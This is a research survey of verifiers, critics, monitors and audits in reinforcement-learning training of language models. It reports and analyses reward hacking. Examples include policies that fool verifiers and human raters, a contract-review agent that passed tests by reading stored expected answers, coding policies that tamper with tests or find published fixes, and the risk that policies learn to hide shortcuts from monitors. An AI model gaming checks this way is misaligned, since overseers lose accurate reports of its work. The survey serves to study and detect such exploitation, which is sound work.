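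Choosing the critic's most persuasive objections had no measurable effect in these experiments. That seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' failure with critics that didn't learn, but the amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2, and the answers come from a fixed model, so the answerer can't learn what a particular critic tends to miss.

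### Letting an outside check settle the objection

A critic can't win with a false objection if something more reliable than the verifier's impression decides whether the objection is true. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name one specific thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside validator checks only that. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the answerer 0; otherwise the rewards are swapped.

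Wu and colleagues derive this from the requirement that a good answer meet every criterion. An answer passes all its checks exactly when it passes the one it is most likely to fail, so a perfect critic would make the other checks unnecessary:

$$\max_{\text{answerer}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; E[R(s, a, c)]$$

Here R is 1 if answer a to prompt s meets criterion c, and 0 otherwise. The critic chooses c to make R as low as possible. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and one is false. Checking one claim at random finds the error 2.5% of the time. A critic that picks out the false claim half the time makes one check 20 times as likely to find it.

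In the main test, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks. Training that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks. The final measurement used the same fact-checking tool as training, so some of the gain could come from the tool's errors. On programming benchmarks with their own tests, the method used about a tenth of the training problems and scored slightly higher on average than training against a fixed set of tests (53.2 to 52.3 in one comparison).

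The critic had to keep learning as the policy changed. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of a smaller policy's claims in biographies were correct, about the same as the 81.7% it reached when the critic was trained too. But it did so by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6. In programming, the frozen critic kept proposing tests, but the share that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds as the policy learned to avoid the faults this critic looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

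The validator matters as much. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy was slightly less accurate after training than before. The method therefore suits tasks where individual faults are checkable even though the whole answer isn't. A medical recommendation, for example, can contain many checkable faults, including wrong doses and misquoted trials. But if the critic objects that an essay's argument is shallow, the validator would be another language model, which the critic could learn to exploit.

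### Tasks without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues tested debate training only on mathematics, and they say the most important open question is whether it transfers to unverifiable domains. In mathematics, the verifier can often confirm an objection with a short calculation. If the objection is that a moral argument neglects future generations, the verifier has to judge how much that matters, and a confident tone may sway it more easily than in mathematics.

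Debate could work better in other settings. Kenton and colleagues' verifier had to judge only the final answer, and a flawed solution can still reach the right number, so finding a flaw didn't prove the answer wrong. A verifier grading a research plan could mark it down for a flaw the critic demonstrated, such as a missing control group.

No test of debate training on such tasks seems to have appeared since. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train models on a related game and report misaligned incentives, but their tasks also had checkable answers. The closest experiment on unverifiable tasks is *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), which trains a critic alongside a policy for creative writing and research reports. It compares ways of training the critic and relies on language models for both the rewards and much of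 the final grading, so it can't establish whether a critic delays exploitation.

Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that takes no part in training in place of ground truth. But Liu and colleagues' policies fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 with the same kind of answer, so an answer that fools the verifier may also fool the stronger model. Human experts would have to read at least a sample of the debates and answers late in training, when a critic has had time to learn what persuades the verifier.

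## Training the verifier alongside the policy

In debate training, the critic improves along with the policy, but the verifier that evaluates the critic's objections stays frozen. Developers can also retrain the verifier during the run so that it learns to catch the policy's current mistakes.

### Why a frozen verifier gets worse

A frozen verifier's error rate can rise during training because the policy's answers change. Suppose 90% of the policy's wrong proofs contain an algebra slip, which the verifier always detects, and 10% skip a case, which it never detects. The verifier accepts 10% of wrong proofs. Training removes the slips, because proofs containing them get no reward, but leaves the skipped cases. Once only those remain, the same verifier accepts every wrong proof. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the general point that training a policy against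 a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives.

The usual remedy is a loop:

1. Train the policy against the current verifier for a while.
2. Collect recent answers, especially ones that may have misled the verifier.
3. Get correct grades for them from a better source.
4. Retrain the verifier on these answers and some older ones, then start again.

The source of the answers a verifier is trained on affects how much it improves the policy. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter verifier, each on answers from a different model: the small policy they wanted to improve, a weaker model and a stronger one. All three copies became more accurate on new answers from their own source, but only the one trained on the policy's answers improved the policy more than the untrained verifier did. It raised the policy's average score on five mathematics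 contests from 35.2% to 43.4%, while the untrained verifier raised it to 41.9%. They trained the verifier only once, before the policy started to change, so this is evidence for the second step of the loop but not for repeating it.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The fullest published example of the whole loop is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound one with small gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score.

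Under this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score got full marks even if it had invented the flaw. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the rise may come from the meta-verifier's errors.

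The policy has to write a proof and then assess it. When the researchers simply asked for both, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed this with the reward

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the policy's written assessment. With a perfect rating for the assessment, the rewards are:

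| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always increases the policy's reward if the verifier has detected it. But if the policy detects a fatal flaw that the verifier has missed, it gets 1.00 for not reporting the flaw and 0.76 for giving itself a 0. The reward trains the policy to predict the verifier's score, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

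In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the policy from the verifier's parameters. From the second round on, they started the verifier from a model that combined both skills. The better policy wrote proofs with subtler errors, and the verifier needed grades for these too. At first people supplied them, with the verifier's analyses pointing to possible flaws. Later, more computation took over:

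- The verifier analyses each proof many times.
- The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
- If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a real flaw, it gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps a great deal with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis finds a flaw 20% of the time, 16 independent analyses find it at least once 97% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, a proof with only that kind of flaw gets a 1, and retraining makes the verifier accept such proofs with more confidence.

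In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It reached these scores with a long search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. Mathematicians graded the top-ranked proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence because it relies on that verifier.

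People therefore still graded the first proofs and analyses, spot-checked the automatic labels, and gave the final contest scores. The contest results show that a policy can become very good this way, but not how much of the improvement came from retraining the verifier, because the researchers report no run with a frozen verifier.

### Choosing which proofs experts should read

When experts do supply corrections, their time is the scarcest resource. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a verifier to save it. They assume that right proofs are rare and valuable, so the verifier should reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share of right ones, such as 5%. If a share $p$ of all proofs is right, the number an expert has to read for each right one that gets through is

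$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}$$

where TNR is the share of wrong proofs the verifier rejects and FNR is the share of right ones it rejects.

The obvious method is to have a model grade the whole proof many times and reject it if enough verdicts are negative. As with other kinds of repeated grading, the gains soon level off.

OSVerify, a system by Nie and colleagues, finds errors and confirms them in separate steps. It splits a proof into halves and then quarters, and a model looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with access to the full text. Another step judges each alleged error separately, usually 16 times, as imaginary, minor or fatal. The proof's rejection score is the highest share of "fatal" verdicts that any single alleged error receives.

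With gpt-oss-120b in both roles and at most 5% of right proofs rejected, the system rejected these shares of wrong proofs:

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second step | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

If 5% of research proofs are correct, an expert would have to read about 14 proofs for each correct one when voting filters them, and between eight and nine when the trained system does. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested the system on, so it may perform somewhat worse on new proofs.

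More computation helps most when the limit on false rejections is strict. On the research problems, when no correct proof could be rejected, going from 10 to 30 checks per alleged error raised the share of wrong proofs caught from 38.7% to 56.5%. When up to 10% of correct proofs could be rejected, a few checks were generally enough. Splitting proofs more finely than quarters added little. At the 5% limit, OSVerify beat voting at every token budget tested, and training let it catch 58% of wrong proofs with almost a quarter of the computation. The training labels relied on reference solutions, which the verifier isn't given during testing.

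With stronger models, the system also found errors in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and experts confirmed the errors. The preprints' main conclusions held up after revision.

Like Arbiter, the program verifier trained on fixed data, OSVerify has not yet supplied the reward for a policy in training. Because it limits how often correct proofs are rejected, it accepts more incorrect ones than a reward should. But it suits the second step of the loop, because the proofs it accepts include those that misled it, and an expert who reads those can supply the most useful corrections. The expert still has to look for flaws that the model never proposed.

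### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that retraining the verifier is unavoidable because no fixed reward stays effective as the policy becomes more capable. The argument draws on the team's experience with coding agents.

The argument starts from the premise that a verifier measures only an approximation of what people want. This seems hard to dispute outside formal mathematics. In coding, the approximation is often a set of tests, and the Qwen team found tests that checked something the instructions never mentioned, or even required a spelling mistake in the output.

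The next premise is that training widens the gap between the approximation and the intention, because the policy is rewarded wherever the two differ. This fits well with one of the team's training runs, in which the share of tasks that passed the tests stayed high while the share solved without a known shortcut fell sharply late in training.

The argument also depends on stronger policies finding shortcuts that weaker ones don't. The team had already removed later changes from the code's history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. After that, attempts that tampered with the tests succeeded less often than average (47.3% against 60.0%), but attempts that tracked down an existing solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. Blocking the known shortcuts had therefore left another that still worked. However, this is a correlation within one model's attempts, and other evidence is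 mixed. Larger policies reached their peak sooner against one of Raychev and colleagues' story verifiers, but policy size made no difference to exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments.

The team's remedy was a monitor that reads the whole record of an attempt and penalises suspicious behaviour, such as opening the published fix. After each stage of training, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

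| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have picked the worse model. But the monitor also defines what counts as a shortcut, so a policy that learned to hide shortcuts from it would appear in the first row. The experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor. A monitor with a fixed list might have done nearly as well, so the results support monitoring much more strongly than constant updating.

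The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A verifier's error matters only if the policy can reach it and earn more reward from it than from doing the task. A formal proof checker is a fixed verifier, and a more capable prover doesn't make it less reliable, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what was intended. In the team's own work on web pages, policies exploited verifiers that read the code and looked at screenshots by writing ever longer code, but they didn't do this against a verifier that clicked through the finished page. A better fixed verifier removed the problem, at least for the length of that run.

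Researchers also disagree about how readily policies exploit errors in a fixed verifier. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that some consider training robust to a moderately noisy verifier, while others find that training amplifies the verifier's mistakes. Its experiments suggest a way to partly reconcile these views. Policies exploited an error more when it applied to more prompts, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A fixed verifier may therefore remain usable for a long time if its errors are scattered, but may not if a single trick works everywhere. For essays and medical advice, where general tricks such as padding are known to work, the Qwen team's conclusion is a reasonable working assumption.

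### When the policy grades itself

The simplest way to keep the verifier up to date is to use the policy itself as the verifier. Its grading then changes with every update, but it is likely to miss errors it makes itself.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this on mathematics problems, using the answer key only to measure the harm. One common method has the model answer a question 16 times and rewards the attempts that gave the most common answer. Suppose 12 attempts agree on a wrong number, two are right and two give other answers. The 12 wrong attempts earn 1 and the two right ones earn 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The update then makes that wrong number more common, so it wins by a larger margin in the next round.

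The study measured how far the rewards were from the truth, how closely they followed the model's own confidence, and whether they were too generous or too harsh. During self-rewarded training, errors accumulated and were increasingly on the generous side. In a controlled test where total error was held equal, overly generous rewards did more harm than overly harsh ones, as in the access-control experiments.

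| Source of the reward | Average score | At least one of eight attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model grades its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| The model's most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Two policies' pooled answers | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The pooled method trains two policies on different questions and combines their answers to set the reward. It gives less credit to the most common answer when the policies disagree. It came within 1.4 points of the answer key with no outside information. But the last column suggests that the policy became more reliable at giving answers it could already find, since the share of problems it could solve in eight attempts fell slightly. Agreement is useful while the most common answer is usually right, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both policies share.

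A policy can improve when a copy of itself grades its work. When Whitehouse and colleagues used a frozen copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy as its verifier, the policy's contest average rose from 35.2% to 38.8%. Training that verifier on labels from gpt-oss-120b raised its accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.9%, while the same training raised a 32-billion-parameter verifier from 70.3% to 81.1%. This suggests that the labels were good but the smaller verifier couldn't learn much from them.

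*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that ranks its own answers to open-ended requests against a set of rubrics. To try to keep this self-grading reliable, the developers keep updating the grading side of the model during training with the policy's latest attempts at tasks that have known answers. They hope this also improves its judgement on tasks without an answer key. That is plausible for faults that occur in both kinds of task, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow. But a model can learn from mathematics that a confident tone isn't evidence of correctness without getting better at judging what makes an essay good.

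Moral argument has no such anchor. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt the model wrote eight arguments, compared every pair in both orders, and earned reward for the ones it preferred. The researchers then tested it on other moral questions:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
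| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive but not sounder. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons introduced by "because", and the reward directly favoured words of obligation. It also became a less consistent verifier, reaching no stable preference on 47.3% of pairs of human-written arguments, up from 33.5%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained against a fixed verifier, so the cause may be the reward for good arguing rather than self-grading itself. Either way, the training loop provided no signal to the model when a user's premise was false.

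### Corrections from outside the loop

Joint training can extend the scaling limit if the models keep receiving corrections that don't depend on either model's existing judgments. Otherwise the policy and verifier can drift into shared errors. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and verifiers may adapt to each other while results on independent criteria stagnate or decline. The earlier prover-verifier games avoided this because, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes, their verifiers learned from true labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

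Imperfect corrections can still be independent. If three experts are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Copies of one model share their mistakes, and a stronger model may share them too, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The number of corrections a run needs depends on how rare the exploits are and how quickly new ones appear. If 1% of the highest-scoring answers contain a new exploit, experts have to check about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Goel and colleagues' experts had 45 minutes to compare two research plans. If each answer took that long to check, 300 would take 225 hours. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, blocking one exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 updates, because the policy switched to another. If every round of corrections delayed exploitation by 20 updates,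 1,000 more updates would take 50 rounds and more than 11,000 hours of expert time. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because Lyu and colleagues had planted several exploits in advance. A correction that teaches the verifier about a whole class of mistakes would last much longer.

Corrections are more expensive and less reliable on harder tasks. The specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* became reliable only after reviewing evidence from AI verifiers. DeepSeek's mathematicians also worked from flaws that the verifier had suggested. Such help may be the only affordable way to grade very difficult answers, but it makes the grades less independent, because people are less likely to find a flaw that no model has pointed out. Some of the sample therefore has to go to experts who work without the models' suggestions, even if this is slow.

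In some domains, experts can't supply the missing corrections even with more time. For new forecasts and research plans, the outcome may not be known until long after the training run ends, if ever. For moral arguments, experts can correct false premises and contradictions, but retraining the verifier on their conclusions only brings the policy closer to one panel's views.

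## Detecting exploitation when there is no answer key

A developer can't find the scaling limit from the training verifier's scores, so they need a better measurement of the same answers. In an unverifiable domain, that measurement has to rely on a substitute for the answer key.

A substitute for the answer key has to catch errors the verifier misses, even if it misjudges some answers. Suppose a policy has learned to invent clinical trials in 30% of its answers. A second model that grades 95% of ordinary answers correctly but never looks up citations would still show quality rising. A program that only checks whether each cited trial exists would find the invented ones immediately.

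### Stronger models and panels

The easiest substitute for an answer key is a stronger model that is not used in training, but Liu and colleagues used one, and their policies fooled it. A panel of models from different companies should be harder to fool, provided the models make different mistakes.

Often they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the answer key. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

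$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. However many similar models join the panel, the formula never gives more than 1/ρ, or 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

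More accurate models can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

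It is unclear how much choosing models from different families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference between frontier models from the same company and those from different ones. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The small models are poor graders, but their disagreement could alert a developer to answers that need a closer look.

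These figures come from fixed answers, and training could make the shared errors more common. The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues use also counts only answers that every panel member rejects, so it misses any exploit that fools even one of them.

### Human evaluators

People can be misled too. The best-known evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Learned reward models supplied the reward for the answers, while the reward for the programs depended on passing two simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per answer or ten per program.

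Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 percentage points.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation disappeared. They reran only one of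 the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that many developers shorten texts this way. They also say they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

The original result is therefore weak evidence about training with a well-informed verifier. It is more relevant when the verifier can't get the information it needs. This limitation is artificial for questions about a story but normal for forecasts.

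Giving evaluators an AI assistant doesn't reliably solve the problem. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception, unsafe actions by agents and factual accuracy. By majority vote of three, unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the models. The table shows how often they were right on the questions that the model got wrong, where human judgement is most useful:

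| Assistance | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet offers up to three possible answers with reasons | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini splits the question into parts and suggests answers to them | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, because assisted people did better on the questions the model got right. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the loss.

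Specialists can also fail to act on errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists reviewed a system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct rating (17%).

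The form of the help may matter a great deal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI assistants for people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, the odds that people chose the right legal provision were about 11 times as high with "evaluative" help as with a conventional explanation (95% interval 4 to 28). Evaluative help usually means setting out evidence for and against the options. If 30% of people had chosen correctly with the conventional explanation, about 82% would have done so with evaluative help.

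Listing alternative answers isn't enough, though. Shi and colleagues' raters also saw several. On two of the tests, when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, the raters picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

None of these follow-ups used answers from a policy trained against a verifier. Such answers would probably be harder to judge than ordinary mistakes, because training removes many of the obvious errors.

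### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can test research ideas by having someone carry them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by either experts or a language model, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing who had written each idea. Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers initially rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.00, compared with 4.83 for the human ideas. After the work was done, the ratings were 4.13 and 4.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

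Experts who read only a proposal can therefore overrate a model's ideas, even when nobody has trained the model to please them. This weakens the evidence from Goel and colleagues' experts, who judged research plans that nobody had carried out.

Using old data can shorten the wait for outcomes. *HindSight* (2026) scores ideas by how well they match papers published after a cut-off date. A model judge's ratings showed no difference between two ways of generating ideas, although the scores based on later papers differed by a factor of 2.5. The judge's novelty ratings were negatively correlated with those scores. The scoring method may partly cause this correlation, since novel ideas are less likely to resemble later papers by other people. The method also gives no credit to good ideas that nobody pursued.

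### Checkable tasks mixed into training

Developers can also mix in prompts with known answers, hide the answers from both models, and track how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. If an exploit appears in 30% of the policy's answers whatever the prompt, ten known-answer prompts have a 97% chance of revealing it. But this method finds only exploits that carry over to checkable tasks. For example, arithmetic problems would expose a policy that fakes messages from the grader, but not one that leaves difficult decisions out of treatment plans.

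Some test cases can reveal cheating because no honest system can pass them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an agent that reviewed commercial contracts. One of its 47 test cases mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agent passed all 47 because it had found the expected answers in a stored file. Without access to the file, it passed 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately plants impossible cases.

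A developer could adapt this for a verifier by including questions about a drug that doesn't exist. If the verifier began to reward confident dosing advice for it, the developer would know something was wrong. This would help detect fabrication but not shallow arguments.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second grader. During training, their policy sees only the prompt, while the verifier also sees the rubric. At regular intervals, the researchers show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric in view. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference:

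$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{ij}\right)$$

Here N is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers per prompt, and ℓ is the average log-probability of a token in answer j to prompt i, given either the prompt alone or the prompt and the rubric. The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4, which means a typical token is about 67% as likely without the rubric as with it. A gap of −0.1 would mean about 90%.

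As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, it becomes more likely to produce the rubric-guided answers without the rubric, and the gap moves towards zero. If the policy instead learns tricks that satisfy only the verifier, it presumably moves away from those answers, and the gap stops closing or widens again.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 updates of the panel's score in every run, while the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. Stopping at the gap's peak instead of the verifier's had a small practical benefit, as measured by panel score. In tests with three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81%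 when stopping at the verifier's peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that a drop in the quality of the rubric-guided answers wasn't closing the gap. In medicine, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, always at least 0.45 above the policy's ordinary answers.

The signal can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's medical answers. The gap also depends on how the policy responds to the rubric. If the policy invents citations whenever a criterion asks for evidence, its rubric-guided answers will contain them too, and the gap will close as invented citations become more common in the answers it writes without seeing the rubric. The signal can't be used for tasks that have no rubric.

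### Calibrating a verifier against people

Before training, a developer can compare the verifier's grades with human grades. Few researchers seem to do this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgments.

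Comparing a verifier with reference ratings on a small sample can be badly misleading. Wahi adjusted the instructions of a model that rated code until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of 15 code directories. On all 54 directories, the same instructions matched only 51.9%. If the 80% means 12 of 15, its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 96% even without tuning, and tuning on the same directories biases the figure upward. The labels may explain some of the drop, because senior engineers rated only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. Wahi adjusted a prompt rather than using reinforcement learning, but a developer who tunes a verifier before training could make the same mistake.

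Accuracy also doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are mostly wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models decide whether answers matched a reference. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and varied little between models, but the share of errors that were wrong answers accepted differed by up to 56 percentage points. Suppose two verifiers each make 35 errors in 1,000 verdicts. If wrong answers accepted make up 80% of one verifier's errors and 24% of the other's, the first gives 28 undeserved rewards and the second about 8.

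Selection error and exposure are more informative, but both describe the verifier and the policy at only one point in time.

### Audits that lose their value

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how the obvious remedy, repeating the audit with the policy's latest answers, can go wrong when a verifier checks only one part of the task.

Suppose a treatment plan succeeds only if the dose is safe and the diagnosis is right, and one verifier checks doses. A developer audits it by measuring its discrimination between successful and failed plans. Early in training, many failed plans have unsafe doses, so the dose checker does well. Once the policy has learned to give safe doses, nearly all the remaining failures are wrong diagnoses, which a dose checker can't detect. The audit result is

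$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where q is the share of failed plans that have a safe dose, $A_{\text{own}}$ is the discrimination between successful plans and those with unsafe doses, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the discrimination between successful plans and those that fail only on the diagnosis. For a perfect dose checker these are 1 and 0.5, so the result is 1 − q/2. As q rises from 0.33 to 0.97, a perfect checker's result falls from 0.83 to about 0.52, close to chance.

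Cieślak and Łubiński measured almost exactly this fall in an experiment with engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement. They also found it on GSM8K school mathematics, where the measured value for a perfect check of the answer's format fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the policy improved. A developer who acted on these results would replace a working verifier.

Retraining the verifier can make it much worse. In another experiment, models designed software to analyse heart recordings within a device's memory and time limits. A verifier for these limits separated valid designs from invalid ones perfectly. Cieślak and Łubiński then retrained it on the improved policy's designs, labelled by overall success. Its discrimination on the original policy's designs fell to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the model and the type of verifier. When they used the retrained verifier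 to help choose among 16 designs, more of the chosen designs broke the limits.

Labelling the designs only for the limits was safer, but discrimination still fell to 0.77 in one of four settings because the improved policy produced few failures to learn from. Adding designs from the original policy prevented the damage in all four settings. The verifiers were small and weren't language models, and the researchers didn't continue reinforcement learning with the retrained ones, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in a real training run.

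An audit done once before training may not be enough, because the verifier may be worse at ranking the later policy's failures than the earlier ones. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's tests, $A_{\text{own}}$ fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on different outputs, and a forecast based on the earlier value missed by 0.10. A developer therefore needs to retest old failures to check that the verifier still catches them, and examine new answers to find exploits that didn't exist before.

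### How far results from mathematics carry over

Because every substitute for an answer key has gaps, researchers mostly measure the limit in mathematics and hope that the result carries over. The table lists the main ways mathematics differs from essay writing, medicine and research judgement, and how each difference would bias an estimate of the limit in those domains. "Too high" means that exploitation would overtake real improvement sooner than estimated from mathematics.

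| Difference | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| A verifier can recompute a sum but not the quality of an essay | Too high |
| Marking only the final number ignores padding and omissions | Too high |
| Researchers can use the answer key to pick the best point in a run | Too high |
| Many runs are short and use small policies, so they may end before some exploits appear | Too high |
| Some researchers plant exploits before training begins | Too low |
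| Some policies have little left to learn from easy problems, so gold reward can't rise far | Too low |
| Mathematics gives a searching verifier little to look up, while medicine has guidelines and trials | Too low |
| A critic can find a real flaw in a solution whose final answer is still right | Too low |

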